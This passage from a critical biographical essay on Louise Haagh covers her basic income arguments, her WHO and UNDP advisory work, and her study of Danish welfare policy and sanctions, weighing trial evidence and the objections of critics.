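On 30 June she spoke in Guernsey, a self-governing island of about 63,000 people in the English Channel, at a conference on how its inhabitants might live to 100. She described basic income as a chance to rethink social insurance, and used the Danish word *selvstændiggørelse*, roughly "becoming able to stand on one's own". York reports that the founder of the charity behind the conference changed his thinking as a result, and that in 2019 the island's chief minister was considering basic income for a twenty-year plan. The evidence for the claim about the chief minister is two emails.

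### Income security and health at the WHO

Haagh's longest advisory role was with the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO), from 2017 to 2021. The office was preparing its first report on health equity, and Haagh joined its expert advisory group, which met twice in Copenhagen in 2018. She and Barbara Rohregger also wrote a technical report, *Universal basic income policies and their potential for addressing health inequities*, which the WHO published in June 2019 for a conference in Ljubljana, Slovenia.

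York claims that Haagh's foundation model, in which a basic income forms a permanent floor under insurance and services, "fundamentally reshaped" how the WHO understood income and health. The best evidence is a sentence York quotes from the WHO's September 2019 equity report, in which the WHO finds that income security systems do most to reduce health inequities when they have "an unconditional tier at the base" and contributory schemes on top. This is recognisably Haagh's design, but "unconditional tier" is a broader term than basic income, because a benefit can be free of work conditions and still go only to the poor.

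The other evidence is weaker. Participants from 33 countries and from international organisations adopted the Ljubljana conference's statement by acclamation. The head of the WHO office that commissioned Haagh said that three of the statement's recommendations incorporated her report's proposals on "new models of financial protection", but adopting that phrase did not commit anyone to a basic income. The same official supplied much of York's testimony and had reason to present the work she had commissioned as a success. Haagh clearly influenced the drafting of a WHO report, but York does not show that any health ministry changed its policy because of it.

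She continued the work with the UNDP. In November 2020, she and Mansour Ndiaye, the UNDP's head of inclusive growth, wrote a position paper on basic income after Covid-19. According to York, the paper incorporated much of the WHO report.

Haagh had told the BBC in 2016 that basic income did not need pilot studies to justify it, since its purpose was to make support "more humane". Trials can, however, test the argument that basic income improves health, and BIEN summarises several. From January 2017 Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years, whether or not they looked for or found work. They used 8 to 11 per cent fewer psychotropic drugs, such as antidepressants, but researchers found no significant effect on the other health outcomes they measured. In Texas and Illinois, 1,000 adults on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received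 $50. Stress fell at first but then returned, and there was no lasting improvement in physical health.

These results are weaker than one might hope from the WHO work, but both payments had an end date, and Haagh's argument concerns an income that people can count on for life. A trial in Kenya suggests that this difference matters. After two years, villagers promised twelve years of monthly payments had received about as much as those on a two-year scheme, but they had saved and invested more. The Finnish and American trials were too short to show whether a lasting promise also makes people healthier.

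## Her argument for basic income and her study of Denmark, 2015–2026

As chair of BIEN, Haagh represented people who supported basic income for many different reasons. She set out her own in several short articles in 2017 and in a book, *The Case for Universal Basic Income* (2019). She hesitated when the publisher proposed that title, because she had always considered herself "a skeptical supporter rather than an outright advocate". The Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a British charity, called her "a cautious advocate" in *Basic income a good work intervention* (2017). She has few doubts that people are entitled to a basic income, but she is cautious about how much it can achieve.

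### Why income security is a democratic right

Taken together, the articles and the book contain this argument:

1. Everyone has an equal interest in "existential security", a basis for living that does not disappear with a single job, relationship or benefit.
2. Where people need money to live, those with no other means can have this security only if their income does not depend on the decision of an employer or an official.
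3. A democratic state owes its citizens the conditions for standing as equals, and already provides schooling, health care and the vote without asking who deserves them.
4. It should therefore also guarantee everyone a basic income, for life and without conditions.

In *Public purse*, a March 2017 article for the RSA's journal, Haagh called the lack of such a guarantee the basic mistake of the post-war welfare state. European governments had made schools and hospitals universal but expected working-age adults to live on wages. Haagh thought that conditional support gave those who could not live on wages a "servile status" towards other people and the state. She also thought it unfair that people without an inheritance have to account for each job application, when those with one can wait for a suitable job without answering to anybody.

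Haagh's objections to benefit sanctions and means tests do not obviously show that the state should pay everyone. When she gave evidence to MPs in Birmingham in January 2017, another witness, the social security consultant Declan Gaffney, said that a minister could easily soften Britain's benefit sanctions. According to the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), Haagh answered that anyone who wants to ease sanctions is "really transitioning towards basic income". That does not follow, since a government can abolish every sanction and still means-test its benefits. Her objection to means tests is stronger. They make people use up their savings before they get help, so the poor cannot build anything up and people slightly better off fear losing what they have. But a higher limit on savings would remove much of that problem and cost less than a basic income.

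Haagh told the MPs that she saw no difference in principle between guaranteeing income and guaranteeing education or health care. The costs differ greatly, however, because healthy people use little health care, while everyone would draw a basic income in full. She cited calculations by Malcolm Torry, later BIEN's general manager, for a payment of £60 a week with income tax rates three percentage points higher. A single unemployed person then received about £72 a week, so the poorest would still have needed means-tested support. Peter Alcock, the critic on the panel, concluded that a basic income was "either too expensive or it isn't worth having". Haagh replied that it was meant to improve basic income security "and that is all". According to BIEN, the committee concluded that the idea "risks being a distraction from workable welfare reform".

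### The pivot and the foundation

In *Basic income as a pivoting reform* (2017), Haagh argued that a basic income would make other policies for human development more effective. The book explains that she took the image of a pivot from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who had used it for states that are strong because they do not rely on any one other state. People are similarly secure when they have a job, savings, public services and a basic income, because they can lose one and still rely on the others. BIEN's *Louise Haagh* reports that she also called the reform pivoting because it would give other institutions a stable sum of money to build on. For instance, a union might negotiate sabbaticals knowing that its members would have some income while away.

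Haagh still held that a basic income was necessary but not sufficient for freedom. In a later chapter, *Universal Welfare Design in a New Age*, she distinguishes four kinds of control over time, each with its own requirements.

| Kind of control | What it allows people to do | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Count on a basis for living | Unconditional basic income, services and housing |
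| Dynamic | Stay in an activity and progress in it | Stable occupations, including long-term jobs |
| Static | Combine work, care and leisure | Manageable workloads and less competitive pressure |
| Cooperative | Deal with others on equal terms | Regulated hours, free time and free childcare |

A basic income contributes directly only to constant control, which also requires services and housing. Haagh believes the four kinds of control reinforce one another. She points to a pilot in India, where a basic income had greater effects in villages with established support networks, such as that of the Self-Employed Women's Association. Those networks supplied time and organisation that the cash could not buy, and she argues that a national scheme would have to pay for them.

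Her foundation model, which she also set out for the WHO, follows from this. On top of a permanent basic income, people who had paid in would receive unemployment insurance if they lost their jobs, and those with greater needs would receive extra support. Haagh had been more tentative before the MPs in 2017, when she said there was "absolutely no reason" not to combine a basic income with contributory benefits but did not commit to doing so.

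The model also sets her apart from Van Parijs. In Haagh's description, he treats resources like the contents of a shipwreck and asks how to divide them fairly. She asks what people need to develop, and regards the equal payment as a means to that. The difference matters when governments consider one-off capital grants, which British proposals have put at between £25,000 and £50,000. If justice requires only equal shares, a lump sum may do nearly as well as a regular income. Haagh objects that someone can lose a lump sum in a failed business and then have no security. Others may feel that this person has already had a fair chance, which makes it easier to justify means tests and sanctions.

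### Automation and the duty to contribute

Much of the interest in basic income in 2017 came from forecasts that machines would take people's jobs. The RSA's editors introduced Haagh's article with the words "a democratic right rather than a solution to unemployment". In *Basic Income's Radical Role* (Social Europe, 2017), she said more explicitly that neither automation nor the spread of insecure work was the fundamental reason for a basic income.

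In *Basic income*, a 2017 exchange with the Finnish social policy professor Heikki Hiilamo, she agreed that existing benefit systems were failing badly enough to justify a basic income without any forecast of job losses. She also thought that arguing from job losses sounded passive, and that this was one reason unions disliked the argument. Governments can help to decide what people do when technology replaces their work, and she suggested care, health promotion and conservation. A basic income may give people more say in such decisions, but it will not train nurses or create jobs for them. In the book she adds that defending basic income as compensation for the global economy risks justifying that economy.

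Her case therefore does not depend on predictions of mass unemployment, which have failed before. Gaffney reminded the MPs that supporters of basic income had expected permanent mass unemployment in the 1970s and 1980s, and that interest faded as employment recovered. But if paid work did become scarce, her design would lose one of its main sources of freedom, which is stable occupations. The technology she worries about in the book is the kind officials use. The threat of losing one's subsistence is coercive, she writes, "whether done by a computer or a public official".

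Haagh wrote her Social Europe article in reply to Ruth Lister, a Labour peer and emeritus professor of social policy. In *Coming off the fence on UBI?*, Lister said she was "coming round to the idea" of a basic income that complemented existing benefits, but she still worried about what would happen to the duty to contribute. The economist Tony Atkinson had proposed a "participation income" for people who contribute through work, study or care, for example. Haagh thought he was asking one policy to do too much, since officials would have to measure contributions at great expense and people would learn to satisfy the test. She wanted only a partial separation of income from work, in which everyone would receive a basic income and anyone who wanted more would still have to earn it.

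Haagh admitted that a few people might live modestly on a basic income all their lives, and that this raised "tricky ethical questions". She replied that society already pays for many things with no market return, such as treating people injured in risky sports or educating people who later stay at home. This addresses the cost better than the fairness. Lister also worries about what people who can contribute owe to those who do, and that worry would remain even if supporting people who don't contribute cost almost nothing.

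### Denmark and the Equality Paradox

Haagh tested her view of basic income and the welfare state on Denmark. In *The Developmental Social Contract and Basic Income in Denmark* (2018), she set out to explain why the country was moving towards a basic income even though many Danes did not want one. Some Danish municipalities had begun to give benefits without conditions. About half of Europeans told pollsters that they liked the idea of a basic income, but people in the Nordic countries were more sceptical.

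Haagh began with the Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme, who in 1998 described a "paradox of redistribution", in which public pension systems that paid higher earners more could leave pensioners more equal overall than systems that paid only the poor. Better-off people stayed in the public system because it protected their own standard of living, and their contributions kept it well funded. Later researchers found a weaker link between targeting and inequality. Haagh replied that wages had become more unequal, so the public sector had more inequality to reduce.

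She extended the idea from pensions to the whole welfare state. Since 1907 Denmark has combined basic assistance with voluntary, state-subsidised unemployment insurance. Some supporters of basic income object to the subsidy because insured workers already get more, and Haagh concedes that they have a point. But she argues that secure jobs and good insurance also raise the minimum. In 2013 the lowest Danish benefit for a single person over 25 was about 7,800 kroner a month after tax, compared with about 2,756 kroner in Britain, excluding housing support. Denmark's higher wages explain some of the gap, though Haagh would say that its unions and insurance help keep wages high.

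Her "Equality Paradox" applies this reasoning to basic income. In a country with wide income gaps and little insurance, a basic income would change little for well-off people and be almost all that poor people had, so it would work as poor relief even though everyone received it. In a more equal country, most people could combine it with insurance, training or an agreement their union had won. The paradox is that a basic income works best where inequality is lowest, even though inequality is a common reason for wanting one. This fits her earlier view that social democracies are the best place to introduce it.

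### From flexicurity to sanctions

Haagh attributes Denmark's move away from those favourable conditions to flexicurity, which combines easy hiring and firing with income support and training for the unemployed. Employers hire for about a quarter of Danish jobs each year, so the model depends on good support between jobs. In 2010 Denmark cut the maximum period of unemployment insurance from four years to two and doubled the qualifying period to one year. Over the next five years, an estimated 80,000 people fell out of the insurance system and came to rely on means-tested assistance.

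They also became more exposed to sanctions. By Haagh's figures, insurance funds sanctioned fewer than 4 per cent of their unemployed members, while the municipalities that run basic assistance used sanctions far more often. The share of young people entering manual trades through apprenticeships and similar training fell from over 40 per cent in the 1990s to just under 20 per cent. Weaker insurance coincided with stricter rules, as in her earlier account of Britain. Haagh calls sanctions a "last resort" of governments that have given up their other tools.

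Danish officials then began to question the policy. One government report found that municipalities that used sanctions most were less effective, and another called sanctions too harsh. According to Haagh's accepted manuscript, sanctions peaked at 23.9 per cent of the unemployed in 2011, fell gradually, and dropped more sharply to 16.6 per cent with a reform in 2014. She attributes the decline to a Danish tradition of rights and public scrutiny, and contrasts Denmark with Britain, where sanctions did not ease as the government introduced Universal Credit, its new combined benefit.

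The size of the fall is uncertain because the manuscript gives the later figure as a share of "all benefit recipients". If that group is larger than the unemployed, the percentage would be lower even with the same number of sanctions. The decline also began three years before the reform.

Haagh's figures on people who dropped out of the system raise a further difficulty. She suspected that sanctions discouraged some people so much that they stopped claiming and were left with neither earnings nor benefits. The number in this position fell 46 per cent, from 20,151 in 2010 to 10,971 in 2015, while unemployment fell 25 per cent, so the economic recovery alone seems unlikely to explain the improvement. But the number had already fallen to 11,947 by 2013. Almost nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came before the 2014 reform, some of it while sanctions were at their peak, so something other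 than the retreat from sanctions must have caused most of it.

### The Aarhus trial

Local experiments offered more direct evidence. In Kalundborg, staff reported that participation in job programmes doubled after the town made it voluntary. In 2016–17 Aarhus, Denmark's second city, followed 100 unemployed people who received unconditional grants for their own plans. Officials there told Haagh in interviews that social workers had been sceptical at first but came to value meeting a client "as an equal, as a citizen".

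Most participants had to deal with more basic problems before they could pursue a plan for work, and they spent money on bicycles, computers, driving licences, glasses and dental treatment. One man wanted to buy a van and start a business, but the rules on what benefit claimants could own still applied. Social workers considered hiring the van or having the council own it so that he could continue.

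The story of the van shows how a means test can prevent someone from becoming self-employed. The Aarhus experiment is much less informative as a trial of basic income. Only unemployed people took part, and they received extra money as well as freedom from conditions, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Haagh herself called the evidence from such experiments "very elementary".

### Would a basic income weaken Danish unions?

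At a conference in the Danish parliament in March 2018, a former head of the supermarket chain Irma welcomed basic income. He imagined it alongside more flexible local agreements between employers and staff, with workers free to leave bad employers. Union leaders and the Red-Green Alliance, a party to the left of the Social Democrats, feared such an arrangement. If the payment was low, people would still need jobs to live decently but might have to accept them with less protection. Sorgenfrei, who led the union confederation FTF, thought collective bargaining would weaken and "the neo-liberals would win". Sørensen, writing from the Red-Green side, preferred a 30-hour week without loss of pay and an end to sanctions.

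Haagh had heard a similar objection from the Scottish MP Mhairi Black, who asked whether employers would stop raising wages once everyone had enough to get by. Haagh replied that people who could refuse an unpleasant job would be able to hold out for better pay. She added that critics could not claim both that wages would fall and that nobody would do the worst jobs. Which of these happens could depend on the size of the payment. A payment that covers living costs lets people refuse bad work, while a smaller one may only make low wages easier to live on. Haagh wants to start with a small payment, so the unions' fear applies most to the early years of her plan.

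Haagh accepts much of the unions' objection. In *What Happens if we Pay People Just to Live?* (2016), Hal Hodson reported her warning that a half-hearted basic income could subsidise companies that offer workers few benefits. In the Danish article she agrees that a low basic income traded for insurance and regulation could reduce wages and weaken unions, but denies that the trade is necessary. She would keep the public subsidy for unemployment insurance and add the basic income to it. This shows that the two can coexist in principle, but the unions were predicting what would happen politically, and Haagh's own account of how Denmark cut its insurance in 2010 gives them good reason for that prediction.

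### Pandemic payments and the cost of inequality

Haagh's book appeared in March 2019. On her *Basic Income* page she quotes the political scientist Andrew Gamble, who called it "an outstanding book". The same page lists four more books under contract, including a handbook with the political theorist Jurgen De Wispelaere. She published an article on economic justice after Covid-19 in December 2020 and two book chapters in 2021. Recent posts on her *Downloads* page include a seminar on income support and an event on ageing, both from 2022.

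In *Universal Welfare Design in a New Age*, written after the pandemic began, Haagh discusses the emergency payments of 2020. She notes that the UNDP advocated a "temporary basic income" but also asked how to stop it from outlasting the emergency. In Haagh's view, a basic income gives people security because it is permanent, so a payment that its designers want to end cannot provide that security.

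In the chapter, Haagh also answers a common objection from public health, that a basic income pays everyone the same although some people need more. The objection compares it to giving a family boxes of the same size to stand on while they watch a football match over a fence, so that only the tallest can see. Supporters of health equity would give the shorter ones bigger boxes. Haagh agrees that people with greater needs should get more, and says that the purpose of the equal payment is to give everyone something permanent to stand on. Her answer has a drawback that Gaffney had pointed out in 2017. If disabled people receive a separate benefit, officials have to decide who is disabled, which brings back some of the testing that a basic income was supposed to remove.

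She then returns to the countries where she began her career. The World Bank had estimated that funding a basic income large enough to reduce poverty significantly would raise the tax burden of the richest tenth of the population from 7.2 to 24.5 per cent of income in Brazil, from 5.4 to 38.4 per cent in Chile, and from 2.2 to 68.4 per cent in India. Haagh calls this an "equity trap". Inequality strengthens the moral case for a secure income, but it also leaves the state dependent on a few rich taxpayers to fund one.

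The World Bank stressed how poor many of these countries are, whereas Haagh thinks the deeper problem is how little of their income they share. Chile supports her view, because it collects only 20.2 per cent of national income in tax, compared with 32.3 per cent in Brazil, even though a larger share of Chile's workers have formal jobs. She attributes this partly to the tax system Chile adopted with its market reforms, under which average earners pay very little. Mozambique fits her view less well, because an effective basic income there would cost an estimated 48 per cent of national income. The country produced only $498 per person in 2018, and sharing that income differently would not make a basic income affordable.
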